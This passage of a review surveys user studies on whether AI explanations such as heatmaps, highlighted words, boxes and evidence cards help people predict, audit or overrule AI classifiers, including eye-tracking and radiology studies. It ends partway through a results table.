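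A third study, *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2022), assigned 501 participants to different kinds of explanation, including Grad-CAM heatmaps alone and similar photographs alone. Similar photographs improved decisions the most. The effects varied from one mushroom to another, and explanations seemed to work best when they showed a reason to doubt a wrong prediction or trust a correct one. Humer and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM may be less useful to ordinary users than people expect. The similar photographs therefore probably produced much of the improvement in the first two studies.

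Similar photographs let people without expertise compare caps, stems and gills directly, just as Senoner and colleagues' non-experts could compare each circuit board with a faultless one. Mushrooms and dog breeds both have deceptive lookalikes, but similar photographs lowered the overrule rate for dog breeds, possibly because the dog experiment showed pictures only of the predicted breed, whereas Forestly showed a picture for each of several candidate species. People who see only one breed can tell that the dog resembles it, but not whether the dog resembles another breed more.

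### Highlighted words in reviews

Lay readers usually know enough to judge the words an AI highlights in a text. For example, anyone who reads English can tell whether "delicious" is praise. If the main obstacle is that people don't understand the highlighted region, highlighted words should work better than highlighted patches in a photograph of a dog.

In their main experiments, published in 2021, Bansal and colleagues tested this with reviews of beers and books. Participants decided whether each of 50 reviews was mostly positive or mostly negative. The AI, a RoBERTa language model, was right on 84% of them, close to the accuracy of people working alone in a pilot. The prediction-only group saw the model's prediction and confidence, and other groups also saw words highlighted by LIME. Each condition had about 100 participants, who learned after every review whether they had been right.

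On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time without AI, 89% when they saw the AI's prediction and confidence, and 88% when the words supporting the prediction were also highlighted. The difference between the last two figures is not significant, because the highlights raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it by nearly as much overall when the AI was wrong. Since the task had only two possible answers, the highlights therefore raised the follow rate and lowered the overrule rate.

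For book reviews, by contrast, highlights improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people found the AI's mistakes on books easy to recognise. Participants may have become warier after seeing a few obvious failures. In a sample of written comments, 30% of the people who judged books said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer. But wariness alone doesn't explain why the highlight group did better than the prediction-only group, because both groups saw the same mistakes. Each set also contained only eight wrong predictions, so a gain of five percentage points would be less than half a review per person.

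The highlights may have had little to add to the confidence score. In each set of reviews, seven of the eight wrong predictions were among the 25 with the lowest confidence. A reader who took extra care with those 25 would have been checking predictions with a 28% error rate, compared with 4% for the other 25.

When one of the researchers chose the most convincing phrases to highlight, people were not significantly more accurate than when the AI chose them. Highlighting evidence for both answers in different colours seemed to make people less inclined to agree with the AI when its confidence was low. But they still had to work out the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

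In the analysed comments, 29 participants said they used the explanations to read faster, and 17 said they used them to check the AI's reasoning. Someone who reads only the marked words sees mainly the evidence that supports the prediction, so knowing what those words mean does little to help them notice when the prediction is wrong.

The same project included law school admission questions, which the AI answered correctly 65% of the time and unaided people 67%. Explanations again lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. These explanations were short written arguments, so the result is evidence about persuasive text, like the text results in the chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, and not directly about heatmaps.

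### Toxic comments and an unreliable AI

With a good AI, heatmaps can raise accuracy just by making people agree with it more often. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, ruled this out by choosing cases on which the AI did badly. Their 480 participants read comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and picked one of four ranges to estimate the share of other people who would call each comment toxic. The AI picked the right range for only 37.5% of the comments. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that it was not entirely reliable.

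Each of the six conditions had 80 participants, who judged 48 comments each. When the display included highlights, the words the AI treated as toxic appeared in red.

| What participants saw | Accuracy | Agreement with AI | Time per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 43.2% | 10.2 seconds |
| Highlights only | 51.4% | 43.6% | 9.8 seconds |
| Prediction only | 52.5% | 53.5% | 11.9 seconds |
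| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 10.0 seconds |

Seeing the prediction made people agree with the AI more, and adding highlights changed neither agreement nor accuracy. Because there were four possible answers, these figures do not give a follow rate and an overrule rate. But they do show how people responded to the AI's errors. When the AI is right, agreeing with it and being right are the same thing, so any difference between agreement and accuracy must come from cases where it is wrong:

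$$\text{agreement} - \text{accuracy} = (1-p)(W - R)$$

Here $p$ is the AI's accuracy. When the AI is wrong, $W$ is how often people give the AI's wrong answer, and $R$ is how often they give the right one. Without any help, $W - R$ was (0.432 − 0.544) / 0.625, or about −18 percentage points, so people gave the right answer much more often than the AI's wrong one. Showing them the prediction eliminated this advantage, raising the difference to +1.6 points, and adding highlights did not restore it (+1.4 points).

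The averages obscure the fact that the effect of highlights depended on the AI's prediction. When the AI predicted that a comment was toxic, highlights made people somewhat less likely to agree, perhaps because they could see that the red words were harmless. When it predicted that a comment was not toxic, little or nothing was usually highlighted, and people became more likely to agree.

Highlights without a prediction had a similar effect. With them, people missed 35.3% of toxic comments, up from 27.6% (p = 0.004), while the false alarm rate fell from 17.9% to 13.3% (p = 0.03). Carton and colleagues think people concentrated on the red words and overlooked toxic content elsewhere. Highlighting can therefore discourage people from checking what is unmarked, although the factory workers in Zug still caught nearly all the defects the AI had missed.

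The one clear benefit was that participants took about two seconds less per comment when the prediction came with highlights. Highlights from a simple list of toxic keywords worked about as well as those from the neural network, so the quality of the method again made little difference.

A person can know what an insult means and still not know whether 40% or 60% of readers would object to it. Highlighting words in red doesn't help with that estimate. Later work on moderation has moved towards explaining a comment's implied meaning. In *BiasX* (2023), a study with over 450 participants, written explanations of this kind helped people recognise subtly toxic posts. This is some progress for content moderation, but it came from giving people different information, not from better highlighting.

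### Answers that people could check

Highlights should be even better suited to question answering, because the passage on the screen contains the right answer. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) showed 136 people short passages, each with a question and an AI's answer. The AI was BERT, an older language model that answers by selecting words from the passage. Each participant judged four right answers and four wrong ones, and did not know how often the AI erred.

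Across all nine conditions, some of which used written explanations, people accepted 515 of 544 correct answers (a follow rate of 94.7%) and rejected 283 of 544 wrong ones (an overrule rate of 52.0%). Their $d'$ was 1.66, so they distinguished right answers from wrong ones far better than most participants in the photograph experiments did. They still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers, although the passages had fewer than 200 words and they could have read them in full.

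Five of the conditions used the same questions and allow a comparison of highlights:

| Highlighted words | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| None | 95 of 120 (79.2%) |
| Integrated gradients | 97 of 120 (80.8%) |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 87 of 120 (72.5%) |
| Chosen by people | 92 of 128 (71.9%) |
| The AI's answer only | 86 of 120 (71.7%) |

Layer-wise relevance propagation traces the model's output back through its layers to the individual words. The differences between the conditions could be due to chance (p = 0.28), and with about 15 people in each, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Since almost everyone accepted the correct answers, any real difference would have to come mostly from the wrong ones. If the follow rate was 94.7% in every condition, the overrule rate was about 64% without highlights, 67% with integrated gradients and 50% with each of the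 other three.

One wrong answer shows how highlights could mislead a reader. The question was what title Genghis Khan received after his death. The correct title in the passage is Khagan, but the AI answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". The highlights included "posthumously declared", which comes just before that phrase in the passage. A hurried reader who sees a word that matches the question right next to the AI's answer has little reason to check the start of the sentence, where the correct title appears.

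Participants rated the highlights chosen by people 1.2 points more helpful on a five-point scale than those from integrated gradients. They also took longer with integrated gradients. Pafla and colleagues suggest that the less helpful highlights led participants to examine the answers more closely, which would explain why accuracy was highest with integrated gradients. This is speculative, because accuracy was nearly as high without any highlights.

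People who trusted the AI more also made fewer correct judgments (a correlation of −0.38). This does not show that good-looking highlights caused the mistakes, because the AI was wrong half the time and a distrustful person would tend to do well whatever the display.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to chatbots, which usually compose their own sentences. BERT's answers always came from a passage that participants could read, so they could check an answer even when the highlights were misleading. If a chatbot answers from what it learned in training, highlights in the user's question show which words influenced the answer, but the user has no passage to check it against.

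## Experiments in which people predict or audit the AI

Some experiments have people judge the AI itself, whereas those described so far had them judge individual cases, such as whether a lung has a lesion or whether a dog is a Gordon setter. In forward simulation, people predict what the AI will answer, whether or not that answer is correct. In an audit, they look at a sample of the AI's predictions and decide whether it is fit for use.

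### Why predicting the AI differs from overruling it

Researchers measure understanding with forward simulation, in which people predict an AI's outputs, because someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict it. But a person may be able to predict an AI without being able to correct it, like the alien in Chen and colleagues' example, which could learn to predict the AI's answers without being able to check any of them. A person may also be able to correct an AI without being able to predict it. A dog breeder, for instance, can reject a wrong label without knowing why the network chose it.

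Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether results from predicting an AI's answers carry over to making decisions with its help. A simulated AI judged from photographs whether meals contained more than a certain share of fat. It explained its answers with either a list of the ingredients it had recognised or four similar meals. In the prediction experiment (forward simulation), 183 people predicted the AI's answers correctly 64% of the time with either explanation. In another experiment, where people judged the meals themselves with the AI's help, the explanations led to different results. When the AI was wrong, people who saw similar meals overruled it 63% of the time, compared with 48% for those who saw ingredient lists.

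People's preferences also reversed, with 62% preferring the similar meals when they had to predict the AI and 63% preferring the ingredient lists when they had to judge the meals. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study an AI's explanations to predict it but can skip them when making a decision. Neither explanation was a heatmap, so the study is a reason for caution about testing explanations by having people predict the AI, but it isn't evidence about heatmaps in particular.

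### People expect the AI to see what they see

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) used forward simulation to test heatmaps. Its 631 participants saw 150 photographs and chose which of two labels "the robot", an image classifier, would give each one. One of the labels was always the true one. The classifier was right on 50 photographs and wrong on 100, and participants got no feedback.

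Each participant saw heatmaps, example pictures of the two classes, both, or neither. The researchers made the heatmaps by covering random parts of a photograph 1,000 times and recording which parts had to stay visible for the classifier to keep its answer. The table compares people who saw no explanation with those who saw heatmaps and well-chosen examples.

| Share of the AI's answers predicted | No explanation | Heatmaps and examples |
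|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When the AI was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All photographs | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Yang and colleagues isolated the effect of heatmaps by pooling all the groups and comparing everyone who had heatmaps with everyone who did not. Heatmaps multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by about 1.5 when the AI was wrong and by about 0.6 when it was right. Applied to the rates without explanations, these ratios would raise correct predictions from 33% to about 43% when the AI was wrong and lower them from 85% to about 77% when it was right.

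Their explanation is that people project their own beliefs onto the AI. Someone who sees a barn assumes that the AI sees a barn too. If the heatmap highlights the weathervane and little of the building, that person may realise that the AI could have answered "flagpole". One finding fits this account. Without explanations, the more familiar the classes were, the better people predicted the AI's correct answers and the worse they predicted its errors. This would be expected if people assume that the AI finds easy what they find easy. Heatmaps weakened both effects.

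However, the heatmaps mainly made people more sceptical of the AI and hardly helped them tell when it would be right. Participants with heatmaps were less likely in general to expect the AI to give the true label, so they did better on its errors and worse on its correct answers. Discrimination, calculated here from how often people expected the true label when the AI was right and when it was wrong, was 0.60 without explanations and 0.65 with heatmaps and examples.

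That scepticism helped because the AI was wrong on two thirds of the photographs. At these rates, the explanations improve overall prediction only if the AI errs on more than about 36% of cases. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the explanations would lower the share of correct predictions from 80% to 75%.

The experiment has two more limitations. Each heatmap explained the answer participants had to guess, so highlighting the weathervane partly gave away "flagpole". No group saw random heatmaps, so the strange coloured overlay alone might have made the AI seem less human.

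When people had to predict the AI's output, a task called forward simulation, heatmaps helped with the AI's errors, but in most decision tasks any benefit came from its correct predictions. Reviews have found a similar split. One reason may be that the gain in forward simulation comes largely from pictures of familiar things. In a decision task, people can reject wrong labels on these pictures without a heatmap, for example when a barn is labeled "flagpole".

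### Predicting a classifier from examples

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed heatmaps only on example pictures so that they would not give away the answer. The 64 participants, all with a technical background, predicted whether a network would report a cat in each of seven photographs and a horse in each of another seven. Next to each photograph, they saw 12 similar ones with the network's results. Half the participants also saw heatmaps on those 12.

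People with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, and people without them 55.1% (p = 0.045). The difference is less than one photograph in 14. The published percentages are enough to work out where it came from:

| What the network did | Predicted without heatmaps | Predicted with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Found the animal | 152 of 192 (79%) | 153 of 192 (80%) |
| Missed the animal | 38 of 128 (30%) | 56 of 128 (44%) |
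| Reported an absent animal | 57 of 128 (45%) | 63 of 128 (49%) |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the network's errors, mostly from animals it had missed. This fits the idea that people overestimate how much an AI detects and that heatmaps correct this, and the heatmaps did not make people worse at predicting the network's successes. But only four photographs showed a missed animal, and Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design does not support conclusions about separate kinds of outcome. Even with heatmaps, people predicted the network's errors slightly worse than chance.

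The heatmaps also changed what people thought mattered to the network. Among participants who saw heatmaps, 84% of the features they named were things a heatmap could mark, such as ears or legs, compared with 55% among those who saw none. Participants without heatmaps talked more about background and colour. Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that heatmaps draw attention away from properties such as contrast or lighting, which can cause errors but aren't tied to a particular place in the image.

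### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) went further in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* by removing the heatmaps before testing people. Participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. They did this three times. About 240 people took part in each of three tasks, with about 30 people per type of display.

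In the first task, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Ribeiro and colleagues had used the same two animals to show that explanations can expose a bad classifier, but they asked people whether they trusted the classifier, not whether they could predict its answers. The second task used two families of leaves that lay people cannot tell apart by shape. The third used red foxes and kit foxes, which the classifier often confused. In the first and third tasks, the classifier was wrong on half of the pictures, so people could not do well just by naming the animal.

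The table shows the average share of the classifier's answers that people predicted correctly over the three tests. SmoothGrad averages pixel-by-pixel gradients over many noisy copies of a picture.

| Display during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
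| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |

Grad-CAM's gain of 21 points on huskies and wolves is one of the largest effects of heatmaps in any experiment. Heatmaps that did not depend on the classifier gave no such gain, so people learned something about this specific classifier. On leaves, the gains were smaller, and SmoothGrad and two other pixel-by-pixel methods were clearly better than no heatmap. On foxes, none of the six methods helped.

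Looking for the reason, Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps that scored better on a standard measure of faithfulness to the network were no more useful to people, and if anything less useful. A better predictor of usefulness was how similar the highlighted parts of the two classes looked. If a heatmap marks the ears of both kinds of fox, people can tell that the ears mattered but not what about them decided the answer. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from just three tasks that also differed in other ways. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis by one of the researchers, concludes that heatmaps are sufficient for finding biases in simple settings but not in complex ones, and turns to methods that try to show what a network detects.

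### Auditing a model before it is sold

An auditor only has to notice that something is wrong with the model, not predict its individual answers. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal-recognition software. Participants saw photographs of dogs with a model's predicted breeds and heatmaps, then rated how likely they would be to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

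One model was sound, and each of the others had a fault. The faults were wrong labels in the training data, a last layer reset to untrained values (as in the model-randomisation test), test pictures of breeds the model had not been trained on, and training pictures whose backgrounds indicated the correct answer.

Participants firmly rejected the first three faulty models, but they said they relied mainly on the wrong breed predictions and little on the heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues also examined the training-label fault in a separate test with birds and dogs, comparing the heatmaps directly. A picture's heatmap looked much the same whether the network had learned the right or wrong label for it, so it gave an auditor almost no sign of the fault.

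Heatmaps could reveal only the background fault, and most participants said that the heatmap failed to highlight the part they expected. The faulty model's median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 with the three heatmap methods, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for the sound model. Yet some participants still recommended the faulty model. Many apparently noticed that the heatmap highlighted an odd location but were not sure this was a reason to reject the model.

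The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, which planted misleading cues such as hospital tags in training images, also included an audit. About half of its 200 participants had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned one group that a model might rely on such cues and did not warn the other. Participants rated models that classified dog breeds on the same five-point scale, and some saw only the predictions.

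| Median rating | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The concept test measures how strongly a feature named in advance, such as a tag, affects the model's answer. People rejected the faulty model only when they used this method and had been warned. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods work when people do not know what to look for. This slightly understates the effect of heatmaps, which lowered the median rating of the faulty model by one point and left the sound model's unchanged. But the faulty model's median of 3 means people were undecided, and warning them did not change it.

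Real auditors also have to pick the right images. They can learn from heatmaps that a model relies on a hospital tag only if they look at images that contain the tag, and at heatmaps for the class that the tag indicates.

### Heatmaps that are slightly off

A heatmap may fail because it misrepresents the AI or because people cannot use it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, separated these possibilities by inventing both the AI and its heatmaps. Their 200 participants saw jagged line graphs, each with an added peak that made it class A or an added valley that made it class B. The lines had other peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the heatmap to know which one determined the class.

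One group saw heatmaps centred on the correct stretch of the line. For the other groups, the researchers shifted the coloured area sideways until it overlapped that stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%. Everyone practised on 20 graphs with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback.

| Overlap with the right stretch | AI's answers predicted | People who named the right pattern |
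|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The drop from 100% to 85% could be chance, but it could also be as large as 15 points. Guessing would give 50%, so heatmaps that were 70% correct were already close to useless, and going from 70% to 55% therefore made no meaningful difference.

The averages do not show how much participants differed. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, while many others stayed near chance. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody got above 75%. Even a correct heatmap only marked the right stretch of the line, and people still had to work out that a peak meant A and a valley meant B. Of the 23 who predicted well, only 12 could name the pattern afterwards.

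People were poor judges of their own understanding. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% overlap 40% still agreed, and at 55% overlap 37% did, although they were predicting hardly better than chance. Self-ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when heatmaps were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), but most correlations were close to zero otherwise. People are therefore unlikely to notice when a heatmap is misleading.

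Baer and colleagues had no group without heatmaps, and their simulated AI was never wrong. Their experiment shows how accurate a heatmap has to be before people can learn from it, but not whether they would overrule a wrong prediction.

### When this could help people overrule the AI

What people learn from a heatmap helps them overrule the AI only if the AI's fault shows up as a wrong location and they know the right one. The husky and wolf task meets both conditions, because anyone can see that the network relies on the snow and knows that it should rely on the animal. The fox task fails the first condition, since the network may use the right part of the fox and still confuse the two species. The leaf task fails the second, because lay people could not tell whether a botanist would use the same parts of the leaf as the network. They learned only which parts the network used, which was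 enough to predict its answers.

The decision tasks fit the same conditions. People can see that a heatmap is wrong when it highlights a speck of dust on a circuit board, but they may not when it highlights a harmless shadow in the lung, because a lesion could well be there.

Even when both conditions hold, a prediction may still be correct when the heatmap highlights the wrong location. For example, a network that relies on snow to recognize wolves will highlight the snow behind a real wolf too. An auditor who discovers that a model relies on bad reasons can reject the whole model, but a clinician with one patient, like those in the Michigan experiment, still has to find the right diagnosis.

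## Where people look and what they say: eye tracking, usage records and interviews

Most experiments on heatmaps record what people decided but not how they reached the decision. Someone who overrules a wrong prediction may have examined the area the heatmap highlighted and recognised a harmless shadow, or may have settled on an answer before looking at the heatmap. Eye trackers, which film the eyes to record where a person is looking, can help distinguish these cases. Logs of who opened a heatmap, and when, provide rougher evidence, and interviews record what people believe they do.

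Four recent studies tracked people's eyes while they worked with AI. The AI's output came with boxes, outlines, symbols or written hints about where to look, but never a true heatmap. The studies are therefore indirect evidence about heatmaps, although boxes and heatmaps both draw attention to one place and away from others.

### Red boxes on chocolate moulds

In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld simulated an inspector's job in a chocolate factory. Participants saw a photograph of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars and had five seconds to decide whether one was faulty. Before each photograph, a message gave the AI's prediction, "faulty" or "okay". In half the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the prediction was "faulty".

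The researchers made up the predictions and placed the boxes by hand, so they could include cases where the AI correctly predicts a fault but the box marks an intact bar elsewhere. Real heatmaps can produce this mismatch, but few experiments isolate it.

Each of the two experiments had 30 people. The table shows results from the second, in which every fault was a small fracture that was hard to see.

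| What the AI did | Share of moulds | Errors, prediction only | Errors, with box | Looked at the fault, prediction only | Looked at the fault, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the fault, box on it | 46.7% | 32.7% | 1.9% | 73.5% | 93.9% |
| Found the fault, box elsewhere | 10% | 29.3% | 54.1% | 74.9% | 53.6% |
| Missed the fault, no box | 10% | 43.1% | 50.9% | 68.9% | 68.4% |
| Cleared an intact mould, no box | 23.3% | 2.8% | 2.2% | – | – |
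| False alarm, box on an intact bar | 10% | 9.5% | 6.7% | – | – |

A well-placed box almost eliminated errors, while a misplaced one raised the error rate from 29.3% to 54.1%. In the first experiment, where many faults were easier to see, misplaced boxes raised it from 17.2% to 27.4%. These errors were all underreliance, because the AI had correctly called the mould faulty.

Most of the extra errors with a misplaced box seem to come from people who never looked at the real fault, rather than people who saw it and dismissed it. Eye tracking showed that participants searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds when the box was misplaced, compared with 2.6 seconds when they had no box. The share of moulds on which they looked at the fault fell by 21 percentage points, and their error rate rose by 25 points. In the first experiment, both figures changed by about ten points.

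The same habit did no harm when the AI raised a false alarm. Participants checked the boxed bar, found it intact and cut their search of the rest from 3.9 to 2.1 seconds, without making more errors. But an intact bar in a red box shows only that the AI's stated evidence is bad. To tell a false alarm from a misplaced box, a participant has to search the other 80 bars.

Based on the published error rates, people in the second experiment followed about 91% of correct predictions with boxes and 76% without them. They overruled about 71% of wrong predictions with boxes and 74% without. The boxes helped people accept correct predictions, even though some boxes were misplaced, but had no detectable effect on how often people caught wrong ones. Half of the wrong predictions were missed faults, which had no box to check.

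For those missed faults (third row of the table), participants looked at the fault just as often in both conditions, and the rise in errors from 43.1% to 50.9% could be chance. This gives no clear evidence that people who are used to seeing boxes take the absence of a box as reassurance and search less.

Chocolate is easy to inspect in one respect, because nothing harmless looks like a fault. Müller and colleagues point out that in other settings a mark may also change how people judge an ambiguous spot, which would make false alarms more harmful than they were here. Two thirds of the moulds had a fault, far more than in most factories. The participants were mostly in their twenties and came from a university's volunteer pool. A few hardly searched beyond the box, a few searched thoroughly, and most were somewhere in between.

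### More checking, slightly better decisions

If misplaced marks do harm by cutting the search short, a display that sends people back to the image might do better. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested such a display with 56 medical students and doctors in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*. Each participant judged whether 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lung, with AI advice that was right on 18 and wrong on 6. Half the participants also had a "View evidence" button.

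The button opened a short written card that named a region to check and the signs to look for there, such as a blunted corner between the ribs and the diaphragm. The card showed no heatmap, confidence score or comparison image, and it did not mark anything on the X-ray. "Verifiable" refers to this prompt to look at the X-ray again.

When the advice was wrong, people with the button moved their gaze between the AI's output and the X-ray 8.52 times per case, compared with 6.04 times for people without it. They also looked at the X-ray for longer (5.12 seconds versus 4.26). The difference in switching was smaller when the advice was right, as one would hope from a tool for checking the AI. But people with the button also took longer overall, and the X-ray's share of their time did not change.

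The evidence on decisions is much weaker. People with the button rejected 56.5% of the wrong advice (95 of about 168 judgments), compared with 51.2% (86 of about 168) for people without it. A rough 95% interval for the difference, which treats the judgments as independent, runs from 5 points worse with the button to 16 points better. Han and colleagues do not present this difference as an improvement in diagnosis, and they say frequent switching can also signal uncertainty.

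People with the button accepted 31.0% of the wrong advice without opening the card or enlarging the image, compared with 37.5% for the others. This comparison is biased in the card's favor, because opening the card counted as checking and only people with the button could open it.

Everyone got wrong advice on the same six X-rays, so the effect of the AI's errors can't be separated from the difficulty of those X-rays. The correct answers came from the NIH's error-prone labels, so some of the advice counted as wrong may have been right. But both groups saw the same X-rays, so neither problem explains why the group with the button switched more. The experiment shows that a display can get people to compare the AI's answer with the image, but that much more comparing may lead to only a few more correct rejections.

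### When the AI misses a cancer

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), the study in which wrong all-clears cut readers' median sensitivity from 71% to 39%, also tracked eye movements. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI system. The system gave each suspicious region a score out of 100 and outlined only those that scored at least 10.

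The AI missed the cancer in 14 of the 60 cases. The typical reader found ten of these cancers without AI and five or six with it. Readers also paused their gaze slightly less often on these cases, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that readers searched less when the AI failed to mark the right area, and so missed lesions.

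That explanation is plausible, but a drop of about 6% in how often readers paused is small compared with a 32-point fall in sensitivity. Some readers may well have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. The researchers also report that search changed only when the AI was wrong. Readers can't know that an all-clear is wrong while they are reading, so one would expect them to search less after correct all-clears too. The test set contained only six of those, too few to show whether they did.

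Readers raised fewer false alarms with AI than without it on 14 healthy cases, even though the AI had marked all of them. Median specificity, the share of these cases that readers correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie reproduces one example, in which the AI outlined three regions in a healthy woman's mammogram, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to call her back for more tests when they read without AI, and only two did with it.

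The low scores could explain this. The study counts a region that scores 10 out of 100 as a false alarm, but a reader may take such a score to mean that cancer is unlikely. The readers may also have become less willing to call women back in general. Between the two rounds, the typical reader's recall rate fell both for cancers that the AI had missed (from 71% to 39%) and for healthy women it had marked (from 79% to 61%). Because the round with AI always came second, such a shift could account for some of the lost sensitivity.

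These marks were outlines with scores, not heatmaps, and Taib and colleagues compared reading with AI to reading without it. They had no prediction-only condition, so the harm may come from the AI's all-clear rather than from how it marks regions. The chocolate experiments did have such a condition, and the option of a box made no detectable difference when the AI missed a fault. Together, the two studies suggest that it is dangerous when an AI fails to flag a problem, and that marks don't remedy this.

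*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), another eye-tracking study published a year earlier, describes a similar change in behaviour more favourably. Radiologists with AI support detected breast cancer more accurately. They looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, which the researchers call a more efficient search. According to Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes*, this AI marked calcifications with diamonds and soft-tissue lesions with circles, again with scores.

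Participants in the chocolate experiments also spent less time searching unmarked areas. This saves time when a lesion lies under the mark but can lead people to miss one that lies elsewhere, so eye movements alone cannot show whether a display is helping.

### When radiologists open the heatmap

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study with 15 mammograms, shows how radiologists use a heatmap when viewing it is optional. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues had 92 radiologists give each breast a BI-RADS category. They hid both the AI's suggestion and the heatmap behind buttons and recorded every click.

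They opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where they had one and kept it open for about 13% of the reading time, or roughly ten seconds. They looked at a chart of the features behind the suggestion for more than two seconds in only 9% of the cases where it was available.

The order in which they clicked is more surprising:

| What they opened | Share of all readings |
|---|---|
| Heatmap, then AI suggestion | 52% |
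| AI suggestion only | 23% |
| AI suggestion, then heatmap | 9% |
| Heatmap only | 8% |
| Neither | 8% |

In about seven out of eight readings in which radiologists opened the heatmap, they had not yet seen the AI suggestion it was meant to explain. At that point, the heatmap could only show them where to look, not help them check the suggestion. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also think heatmaps may have served as a shortcut that led radiologists to concentrate on some areas and neglect others.

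Access to the heatmap made no significant difference to errors. Across the whole study, radiologists chose the right category for 78% of breasts when the AI's suggestion was right and for 28% when it was wrong. When they looked at a wrong suggestion and still gave the right answer, they took 89 seconds, compared with an average of 79, which suggests that correctly overruling the AI took extra work.

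The lack of a difference is weak evidence that heatmaps have no effect, because the comparison of explanations included only three of the seven groups, perhaps 40 of the 92 radiologists. A comparison that small could easily miss a moderate benefit or harm.

The heatmaps were also simulated. A senior radiologist drew them over the areas most likely to be abnormal, and the researchers made up the suggestions. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong, six of them by a single category. A map of the most abnormal area can help a radiologist find a lesion, but it is little help in deciding whether the lesion belongs in category 3 or 4. The errors in the Milan study by Pesapane and colleagues were of the same kind, yet radiologists with heatmaps in that study followed wrong advice half as often.

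### Radiographers who disagreed with the map

Radiographers take X-rays, and in the United Kingdom some, called reporting radiographers, are also trained to write diagnoses. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024) asked 12 reporting radiographers to each assess 18 X-ray examinations of shoulders, arms and hands. The radiographers first gave a diagnosis and marked any abnormality. Then they saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, and finally the AI's diagnosis.

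The AI's diagnosis agreed with the radiographers' majority on 26 of the 30 examinations in the study, but its heatmaps often didn't match the areas they had marked. In 66 of 144 judgments (45.8%) on images where they saw an abnormality, the radiographers said the heatmap matched none of those areas. They said it matched all of them in only 22.2% of judgments.

The radiographers' trust in the AI nevertheless correlated more strongly with their agreement with the heatmap (0.52 to 0.58, depending on the measure) than with their agreement with the diagnosis (0.31 to 0.37). These correlations are not fully comparable, because the radiographers rated their trust separately after each map but only once after each diagnosis.

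The AI rarely changed the radiographers' minds. They disagreed at least partly with its diagnosis in 69 of 216 responses, but they said they would change their own in only 2 of the 216 and that they might in another 35. The study can't show whether they were right to keep their diagnoses, because it had no independent diagnoses and used the majority view of the same radiographers as the right answer.

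In a second study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones looked for abnormalities on X-rays of arms and hands. Each participant read three examinations from a set of 21, and the AI was right on 12 of the 21. As in the first study, participants gave a diagnosis before seeing any AI output, again after seeing the heatmap, and again after seeing the AI's prediction and confidence.

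| | Before AI | After heatmap | After prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
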